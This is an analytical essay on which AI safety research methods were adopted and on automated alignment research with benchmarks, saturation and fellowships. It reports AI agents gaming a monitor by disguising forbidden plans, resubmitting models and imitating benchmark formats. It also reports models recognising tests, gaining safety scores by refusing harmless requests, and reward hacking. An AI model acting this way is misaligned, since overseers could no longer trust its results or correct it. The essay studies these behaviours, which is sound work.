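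*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, published the same year by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot has to learn it, and the person has a reason to teach. For example, while making breakfast she might open a cupboard she rarely uses, so that the robot sees more than her usual route through the kitchen. A robot that is unsure what she wants also has a reason to let her correct it.

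The method assumed a machine that plans using explicit probabilities for what a person might want, and a person who behaves fairly rationally. A language model has no such list of probabilities that anyone can read. Christiano and colleagues did write that their method could be seen as a special case of the game in which the person may only state preferences, which is some evidence that the framing was useful. But they took the basic design of their algorithm from earlier work on learning from preferences, so the game seems to have been more a description of RLHF than a source for it.

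The third case is *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tests that Leike, Orseau and other DeepMind researchers published in 2017. A gridworld is a tiny simulated room made of squares. In one of them, an agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and it can either water the tomatoes or step onto a square that makes all of them look watered. The agent sees this reward but not a second score, which measures how well it does what the designers wanted. The researchers ran two leading algorithms of the time through eight such problems, and neither handled them well. The approach relied on the assumption that lessons from a room with a few dozen squares would carry over to much more capable systems. Ouyang and colleagues later described earlier alignment research as rather abstract, giving work in small artificial settings as an example. They said their own work grounded that research in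 products that customers used.

Last come *penalties for side effects*, which researchers developed for the first of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the better-known versions is *attainable utility preservation*, by Alex Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. It gives the agent some extra goals that have nothing to do with its task and subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them:

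adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (average change in ability to achieve the other goals, compared with doing nothing).

Suppose a cleaning robot would gain 2 points by driving straight through a vase. It has two other goals, which are to put the vase on a shelf and to reach the far door. Breaking the vase cuts its ability to achieve the first from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the average change is 0.45. The penalty is this average multiplied by λ. If λ is 10, the penalty is 4.5 points, which outweighs the 2-point gain, so the robot goes around the vase. The penalty also applies to actions that increase the robot's ability to achieve its other goals, which should discourage it from collecting keys it doesn't need.

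This calculation works only if "doing nothing" is well defined and the agent can estimate its chances of achieving several goals after every step. Both conditions are reasonable to assume in a gridworld, but not for a coding agent on a company's servers, where each command may affect thousands of files. In practice, developers limit what agents may touch and have them ask people for permission. The agents in Anthropic's study spent much of their time waiting, partly for such permission.

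The inventors of the four failed methods expected game-playing agents that learn from reward, but so did Christiano and colleagues, whose first experiments used the same sort of agent. That expectation alone therefore doesn't explain why the four methods failed. RLHF could be applied to language models because it needed only a model that produces something and a person who can compare two examples of it. The gridworld methods needed much more, such as a complete description of the situation or a list of possible goals.

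Effort after publication probably also affected which results were adopted. RLHF looked unpromising on language models in 2017, but a team kept working on it for years. Perhaps nobody has put comparable effort into adapting side-effect penalties to coding agents, and they might work if somebody did. An AI agent could now try several adaptations in a week, which is a reason to postpone such work and to write down clearly what the old methods were supposed to achieve.

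### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is a mixed case. A language model represents each word it reads as a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network meant to translate the list into something people can read. It learns a dictionary of perhaps a hundred thousand patterns and describes each list as a sum of a few dozen of them. Training rewards an accurate description and penalises using too many patterns. Researchers then label a pattern by looking at when it appears. In 2024, Anthropic found a pattern in one of its models that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge constantly.

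Safety researchers hoped SAEs would reveal things such as deception without anyone having to know in advance what to look for. Many groups worked on them in 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind trained SAEs for its open Gemma models and published them.

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with a *linear probe*, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples to draw one dividing line through the model's numbers. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training examples. SAEs trained on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. One likely reason for the gap is that an SAE's description leaves out some information that a probe can still use from the original numbers. The team announced that it would give basic research on SAEs a lower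 priority, but it didn't abandon them. In late 2025, DeepMind released a second set of SAEs for newer Gemma models.

Meanwhile Anthropic used SAEs to audit models. In 2025, its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other tools. The fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's internals or its training data. Searching the training data could also reveal the aim, so the result doesn't show that SAEs were necessary. Later that year, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described using SAEs before release to find out which patterns had grown stronger during training. Some of them seemed to involve recognising a situation as fake or suspicious. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

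That meets the definition of adoption, because a developer used the tool while testing a model it was about to release, although the card doesn't show that the finding changed the release decision. It also suggests that SAEs are useful when auditors don't yet know what is wrong with a model and so have no examples to train a probe on. The DeepMind team had labelled examples of what it was looking for, so a simple probe was enough. People who check research by AI agents for errors that nobody anticipated will often be in the same position as those auditors, so the work on SAEs may turn out to be more useful than the results of early 2025 suggested.

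### What survived from each case

| Case | Method | Framing | Data | Code | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | Widely used, with most parts replaced | Learning a goal from people's comparisons | Little, since developers collect new rankings for new models | OpenAI built new software for language models | Christiano and Leike both worked on InstructGPT |
| Constitutional AI | Used at Anthropic and DeepSeek | Feedback based on written principles | The first principles are public, but Anthropic has replaced them | Prompts are public; later use unclear | Several inventors still help run Anthropic |
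| Safe interruptibility | No documented use | Whether AI systems resist being stopped | None | None needed for the main result, a proof | Orseau worked on the gridworlds |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | No documented use | Partly, as one description of RLHF | None | No documented use | Hadfield-Menell worked on side-effect penalties |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | No documented use by developers | The gap between visible reward and hidden purpose | The test rooms | Public, and later used to test side-effect penalties | Leike and two others also worked on the 2017 RLHF paper |
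| Side-effect penalties | No documented use | Partly, as a concern about AI agents doing unrequested damage | None | Used in research only | Some researchers also built the gridworlds |
| Sparse autoencoders | Used in audits at Anthropic, lower priority at DeepMind | Looking for readable patterns inside models | Public dictionaries, each tied to a particular model | Public | DeepMind's team moved much of its effort to other interpretability work |

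The framing column is the fullest, but this supports the argument for setting out problems less than it seems to, because a framing is vaguer than a method and it is easier to claim that one survived. Researchers would probably have asked whether AI systems resist being switched off without Orseau and Armstrong's paper, since people had discussed the question for years. The RLHF row is a better test, because researchers mostly kept using comparisons even when they replaced the algorithms around them.

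The data column is almost empty. RLHF depends on tens of thousands of human rankings, but each set describes what people thought of one model's answers, and developers rarely publish them. Chalkidis found that developers often say little about who provides the rankings, and that recent documents disclose less than earlier ones. The people column is fuller than it looks. No developer is known to use the gridworlds, but three of the researchers who worked on them also worked on the 2017 RLHF paper. Leike split his time between the two in 2017, so somebody judging his work that year by the gridworlds alone would have thought it wasted.

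### How far to trust the record

Seven cases are too few to estimate how often narrow results get adopted. Two were clear successes, so even if the seven were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The cases are also far from random, because people remember methods that succeeded or were famous enough for their failure to be noticed. Most narrow results are probably much less well known than safe interruptibility, and including them would lower the rate.

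Developers also keep some of their safety research private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a researcher on a safety training programme, collects accounts from current and former staff. One former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. The essay also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important generative AI papers. Anthropic staff said they weighed the benefits of publishing against the commercial cost and preferred to publish. According to the essay, which labels parts of itself speculative, ordinary reasons such as the time it takes to write a paper probably explain most unpublished work.

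Secrecy could bias the record in either direction. A developer might secretly use a side-effect penalty in its coding agents, in which case the table is wrong. It might also have tried one, found that it didn't work and said nothing, so that outsiders keep trying the same thing. Public claims of use can instead overstate a method's effect, because a company may prominently describe a safety method that contributes little to how the model behaves. Christiano himself thinks people overestimate RLHF's practical effect compared with other ways of training the same model.

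The two clear successes, RLHF and Constitutional AI, both helped to sell a product. RLHF made models follow instructions, and Constitutional AI produced assistants that refused less evasively and needed fewer paid raters. The essay on closed-door research lists RLHF among the cases that are hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. It also suggests that a developer might hide a safety technique that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. A review of 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 found few or none on some topics, including systems of many interacting AIs. The reviewers did not expect the companies' incentives to work on these topics to grow much.

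Because of these incentives, adoption is limited evidence of a method's value. It shows that a developer found the method useful enough to justify its drawbacks under the rules of the time. No company would have adopted safe interruptibility in 2016, even if it had worked perfectly, because none had a product that anyone needed to interrupt safely. A method with a high alignment tax may likewise go unused until customers or regulators demand it, and cheaper research by AI agents would not remove that obstacle unless it also lowered the tax.

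## Datasets and evaluations

RLHF left few reusable datasets, but tests such as the café researcher's budgets can be used more widely. In an experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August 2026 through Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI agents looked for training methods that would raise scores on publicly available safety benchmarks. The experiment shows how useful existing tests can be to AI researchers.

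### Ten failures and how the agents worked on them

Chen and colleagues chose ten widely studied failures that a released model might plausibly show. For each failure, they gave the agents three to five benchmarks to work on and held out one more.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Some benchmarks the agents worked on | Benchmark kept back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
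| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for an advantage it doesn't need | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | MASK | DeceptionBench |
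| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Reference letters, professional biographies | Stories using occupations from WinoBias |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | ConfAIde, PrivacyLens | Questions on European data law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Tests of chasing a visible score | MACHIAVELLI choices between reward and ethics |
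| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | AbstentionBench | Science questions from SciQ |

These benchmarks were built for other purposes, most of them between 2023 and 2025. MASK uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure and counts a contradiction as a lie. HarmBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. Part of the social-bias material goes back to a 2004 field experiment on whether employers prefer applicants named Emily and Greg to those named Lakisha and Jamal.

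First, four "librarian" agents read the published research on a failure and wrote a shared survey with a recipe for each method. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper describing its top choice. It had to finish the paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't make up a justification afterwards. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that trained on benchmark questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result for the other agents and started again. Researchers call this hill-climbing, which means trying changes repeatedly and keeping those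 that raise a score. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

This has the same form as the PGR score from 2023. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a model scores 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on three honesty benchmarks, and training raises the scores to 0.70, 0.90 and 0.64. The shares closed are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.47, but their geometric mean, the cube root of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, is only 0.34. If the third score hadn't improved at all, the overall score would have been 0, so an agent couldn't get a high score by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

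The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check caught only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points, according to an appendix of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

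### What the agents achieved

The agents raised the scores on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

A further check used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditor invents a situation that might bring out the failure and talks to the model for several turns. A judge then rates the worst thing the model did from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody used the Petri results to choose among methods, so they were a fairer test than the benchmarks. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, at both model sizes.

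The improvements under Petri were smaller than the benchmark scores suggest. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but its audit score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, a difference within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-leaderboard method 2.5 and the best method 2.1. Chen and colleagues looked at only four methods for each of these two failures, so they leave it as a question whether mid-leaderboard methods generally do about as well as the best ones under Petri. Possible explanations include limits on what models can learn from these benchmarks and on how safe such small models can become. If the pattern holds, much of the later progress on the leaderboard raised benchmark scores without improving much else.

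The team also ran twelve agents for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter one. This time the agents tried to fix ten problems at once and were scored using a Petri audit. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. The easiest way to look safer was to refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless ones more often. On the smaller model, the best rejected attempt scored 48 and the best accepted one 22, so without that check the agents would have reported more than twice as much progress while producing a less helpful model.

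In the experiment most relevant to future use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but that procedure has to address far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 also optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. The team did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

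### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had at least a year's experience and a published paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea as its researcher described it and scored it three times with different random starting points.

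The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips for training.

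The comparison favours the agents in two ways. First, the human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, as researchers doing this kind of work nearly always can. Second, the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the top scorer would on average look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues give both caveats and conclude that agents can produce promising methods for people to refine, at a scale people can't match. They add that researchers at leading developers might have done better with more time and resources.

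In Anthropic's deception results, the agents' advantage over human researchers depends heavily on whether averages or best methods are compared. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Both of these methods were based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly.

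The team then tested whether human ideas would help the agents. It started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting points had seemed to help Wen and colleagues' agents on weak-to-strong generalisation. The five ideas made the agents' methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the run most methods came from one family.

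This doesn't show that human ideas are useless to agents, because every run began with a survey of published human research, which the agents relied on heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work. When the researchers removed the survey in one trial, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, but each condition was run only once and repeated runs differ by more than that. Narrow technical results may therefore be useful to agents even if no developer ever adopted them.

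The team found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded them. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission. The monitor could detect the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

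### Why one benchmark was not enough

The agents devised the methods, while people defined each failure and decided how to measure it. Sets of benchmarks were much more useful than single ones. When a team of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for that failure and made the model worse on a third.

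The researchers repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, each using only one of HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. All three teams raised their own score, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference on refusal tests the teams hadn't seen. A second and third benchmark for a known failure may therefore be more useful to future AI researchers than they first appear, since several tests of the same thing can make a field look crowded. The benchmarks need to differ in substance. Chen and colleagues looked for ones that used different scenarios, data or formats but tested the same underlying behaviour, and they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each before accepting it.

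The choice of failures limits the result, because all ten already had public tests. The paper's title changed to reflect this. The earlier title described agents as able to "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, while the later one refers only to "well-characterized" failures. New or very rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve.

### How long fixed questions last

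A test set that agents will use in 2028 has to survive until then, and recent capability benchmarks have not lasted long.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix for each bug without seeing the tests used to check it. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three experts on each. Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped using it, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many tests rejected correct fixes, for example because the fix didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned. The best score was already 80.9%, and a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score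 much above 84%, because the 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the set.

Models had also seen some of the answers. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of the original problems or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it correctly recalled which later software release had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

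OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Epoch AI released the 50 problems of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, in July 2025 and published only two of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In an early run, GPT-5 Pro solved 13%. The record rose to 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a corrected set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, 14 months after the tier's release, GPT-6 Astra solved the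 last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, which might have undermined the results, so Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among those 20, so OpenAI's access doesn't seem to explain the model's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

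METR's main measure of AI agents has a similar problem. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

One way to delay saturation is to use questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored 0%. Because nobody has written the answers, training data can't contain them, though it may contain most of the ideas they require. Alignment research has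 no equivalent of Lean, so human judges would still have to check a model's claimed solution to an open alignment problem.

A saturated benchmark can remain useful with weaker models. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9, and for each failure they picked the small model with the most room to improve. A researcher could therefore keep using an old test on small models for years, but with less and less certainty that the results applied to the strongest models, which might have stopped failing that test and begun to fail in other ways.

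### Safety tests that measure something else

Saturation is hard to interpret in safety evaluations. A model that passes every deception test may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have become more knowledgeable or learned to recognise the test.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave dozens of models a general capability score based on ordinary benchmarks, then measured how closely that score correlated with the models' results on each safety benchmark. For many safety benchmarks, the correlation was strong. TruthfulQA, for example, asks about common misconceptions, and a model that knows more facts will avoid more of them. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work and still report progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

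A benchmark like this is also a poor long-term investment for a funder, because ordinary progress in AI will saturate it even if nobody improves alignment. Benchmarks that measure what a model chooses to do, rather than what it knows, should last longer. A year later, Ren and several of the same colleagues built MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs. They found that larger models were not more honest on it.

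Models have also become good at noticing tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given a random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human raters. A year later, all four Claude models in UK AISI's second round of sabotage tests reliably recognised the tests when asked. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspicion.

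Agents that optimise a safety score could make this worse, because a model that learns to spot tests and behave well in them will score highly. In their longer runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased signs of test awareness in the model's answers. The two untrained models scored 1.000 and 1.002 on a scale where 1 means no sign of awareness. The check depends on what a model writes, so it wouldn't catch one that noticed the test but didn't mention it.

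### What may keep its value

All these problems affect fixed questions most, because models can memorise them, learn to recognise them or become good enough to answer them all. OpenAI advises benchmark builders to protect published questions with passwords and include marker strings that help developers filter them out of training data. These measures slow a benchmark's loss of usefulness but don't stop it.

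Petri avoids part of the problem by storing instructions instead of questions. Each failure needs a short description, an instruction to invent a new scenario and a guide for the judge. For jailbreaks, the auditor must make one clearly harmful request under a pretext it invents, and the judge must not reward a model that refuses everything. A new auditor model can follow the same instructions and produce harder scenarios. Petri is also easy to extend. In the longer runs, the judge rated all ten problems using one set of 548 conversations. Without Petri, the researchers would have needed 30 to 50 benchmarks for every attempt.

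Petri runs on Inspect, open-source software for writing and running AI evaluations that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024. Software like this stays useful after a model does very well on a test, because people can load new tests into it. It does need maintenance, and an agent could probably rewrite it quickly, so its advantage may be that many groups use the same format.

Petri's flexibility makes its scores harder to compare over time. A stronger auditor may find more misbehaviour in a model that hasn't changed, so researchers who want to track progress have to keep the old auditor or audit the old models again. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge in the main experiments. If Sonnet failed to recognise some behaviour as deceptive, it would miss that behaviour in both roles.

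Human baselines record how people perform on the same task, and they remain useful as models improve. Later researchers can compare new agents with the 30 human ideas if they use the same benchmarks. A weak baseline will stay weak, though somebody could still give the same 28 people a week to test and improve their ideas. Baselines for unaided people will be harder to collect later, as fewer researchers work without AI. Even in this study, participants could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas.

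Records of real failures may be the hardest to replace. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures in the next generation of AI from the failures of earlier generations. They also want a tool that turns a few examples of a newly found failure into a realistic test. Both depend on someone keeping the examples. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the logs recorded real behaviour, so no test author had to imagine it. No agent can recreate such logs in 2028 if the developer has deleted them, and outside researchers can't use them unless the developer shares them.

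### Whether AI can build good tests

The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* recommends building alignment benchmarks before automated researchers arrive. People would have less reason to do this if agents could soon write good benchmarks, but the post suggests that writing them seems to require deep understanding, which may be hard to automate. It says automated researchers might make a year's worth of today's progress on alignment methods in a day if they turn out to be much more powerful than people, but suggests that this wouldn't apply to benchmarks.

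OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers some evidence about how well AI can find faults in an existing test, which is one part of evaluation work. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task, judging 200 broken. A separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two groups broadly agreed on what was wrong, and OpenAI concluded that AI had made such audits much easier.

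The agents did worst on the fault that matters most for hill-climbing, tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Engineers identified this fault more often than any other, in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted process found it in 4.1%. Unlike a test that rejects good work, a weak test rewards an agent for bad work, and an agent that tries 150 methods has 150 chances to exploit that weakness. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had already flagged, so nobody knows how many faults both groups missed.

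Human-made tests set a low standard for AI-written tests to beat. Three experts checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and specialist mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, yet both contained many errors. An AI that wrote equally flawed tests at a hundredth of the cost would still be useful if people could tell which tests were flawed. They can run the solution to a coding problem or check a mathematical proof, but for a deception test they need to know what the model believed, which is much harder to establish.

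The blog post describes a further difficulty with tests for cheating. Researchers can plant a weakness in a task and see whether a model exploits it, but testing a model much more capable than people would take a subtler trap than people could design. People would then need trustworthy AI to build the tests, and tests to decide whether that AI was trustworthy. The post recommends planning for a process that keeps producing new benchmarks, with each generation of AI helping to test the next, instead of expecting any single benchmark to last. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that idea, since their agents wrote none of the benchmarks that counted towards the results. People chose them all, and the team lists a tool for turning newly found failures into tests as future work.

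## Trained researchers

Most researchers need years of experience before they can choose good benchmarks for AI agents. Someone who starts a training programme in spring 2027 may finish just as AI agents take over the experiments she has learned to run. Her training would then be useful only if she stays in the field and still has work to do there.

### What training programmes report about their alumni

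MATS is a fellowship that places newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for 12 weeks. For summer 2026, it offered each fellow $15,000 to live on, $12,000 for computing power, and housing. MATS has published several sets of figures on what its alumni do next. The table compares two of them with a study of nine fellowships, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, and the results of an introductory course on AI safety.

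| Group | People covered | Share in safety work | How the figure was collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, first four cohorts (2021–23) | 72 of about 157 | 78% | Survey of alumni, 2024 |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | Not stated | 80% | No method given |
| Nine fellowships, including MATS | 647 | About 80% | One person's reading of career profiles, with AI tools |
| Introductory course | 342 | 37%, up from 5% on entry | CVs, online profiles and a survey, 2024 |

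The 78% could be much too high or too low. If nobody who ignored the survey was still in alignment research, the true share would be about 36%, and if everybody was, it would be about 90%. The figure also includes the 29% of respondents who were researching independently, without a job in the field. One respondent to the MATS survey had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. The study of nine fellowships is also imprecise. It used no formal definition of working in AI safety, and its author called the result directional. About 11% of those alumni had taken another fellowship afterwards, so some of the people counted as still in the field may have been trainees.

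None of these figures shows how many people a programme added to the field. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. Those selected might have found a way into safety research anyway. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, argues that many of them would not have, since even very proficient applicants MATS rejects struggle to find good alternatives. He also agrees that an independent evaluation would be better than an internal one. The introductory course at least has a before-and-after comparison, but people who take such a course are often already trying to change careers.

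A later survey, from 2025, has 123 replies, but its employment figures are hard to use. A table in MATS's analysis shows 83–100% of each recent cohort working at AI safety organisations, while the accompanying text puts the share at 50–80% or more. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. The answers on what helped are more informative. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Much of what the programme gave them was therefore evidence they could show employers of skills they may already have had.

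Alumni went to safety teams at AI developers, to universities and to the UK's AI Security Institute. About a tenth have co-founded safety start-ups, according to MATS. A respondent to the 2024 survey said that one of these start-ups, Apollo Research, would not exist without the programme.

### Where the first human-feedback researchers went

The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had six authors. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until he resigned in 2024, then joined Anthropic, where he co-leads alignment science. The other two, Shane Legg and Miljan Martic, worked at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded in 2010.

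Most parts of the 2017 method have since been replaced, but two of the organisations these people started, METR and Anthropic, appear throughout the evidence on automated research. The six are an unusual group, and Legg was already running a leading AI laboratory before he worked on the paper, so their careers can't show that the research or anyone's training caused what came later.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recalls that 2015 or 2016 seemed a good time to start working on AI. He says people who started then are now, about ten years later, often senior in non-profits, safety research teams and governments. He thinks someone who has spent ten years rising in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. People who start in 2027 may not have ten years before AI does most of the research.

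### What people do beside AI researchers

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for each human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets as a measure of how much work OpenAI delegates to them, not how many researchers they could replace.

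An intervention may be a correction to the science or a click that grants access to a server, and the two have very different implications for training. *MatHarness* (2026), a study of agents in materials science, separates them with a simple sum:

H = H_cap + H_run.

H_cap is help that people give only once, such as adding a rule to the agent's instructions against killing other users' jobs on a shared machine. H_run is help that every project needs, which in this study meant setting the objective, guiding important decisions and deciding when to stop. Suppose a first project takes 40 interventions, of which 32 are one-time fixes. Ten similar projects would take 32 + 10 × 8 = 112 interventions, or about 11 each. If most of OpenAI's interventions are one-time fixes, its agents could soon need far less help without having learned to choose a research direction.

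Even a few remaining human interventions can matter a great deal. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every intervention in a long project to design new neural networks. A person wrote the initial brief, then told the agent to look for structural ideas when its progress stalled. The person also made it read its full research log at the start of each session, and later required bolder hypotheses and gave five example directions. The agent tested adaptations of all five, so the study counts these examples as an intervention that shaped the research.

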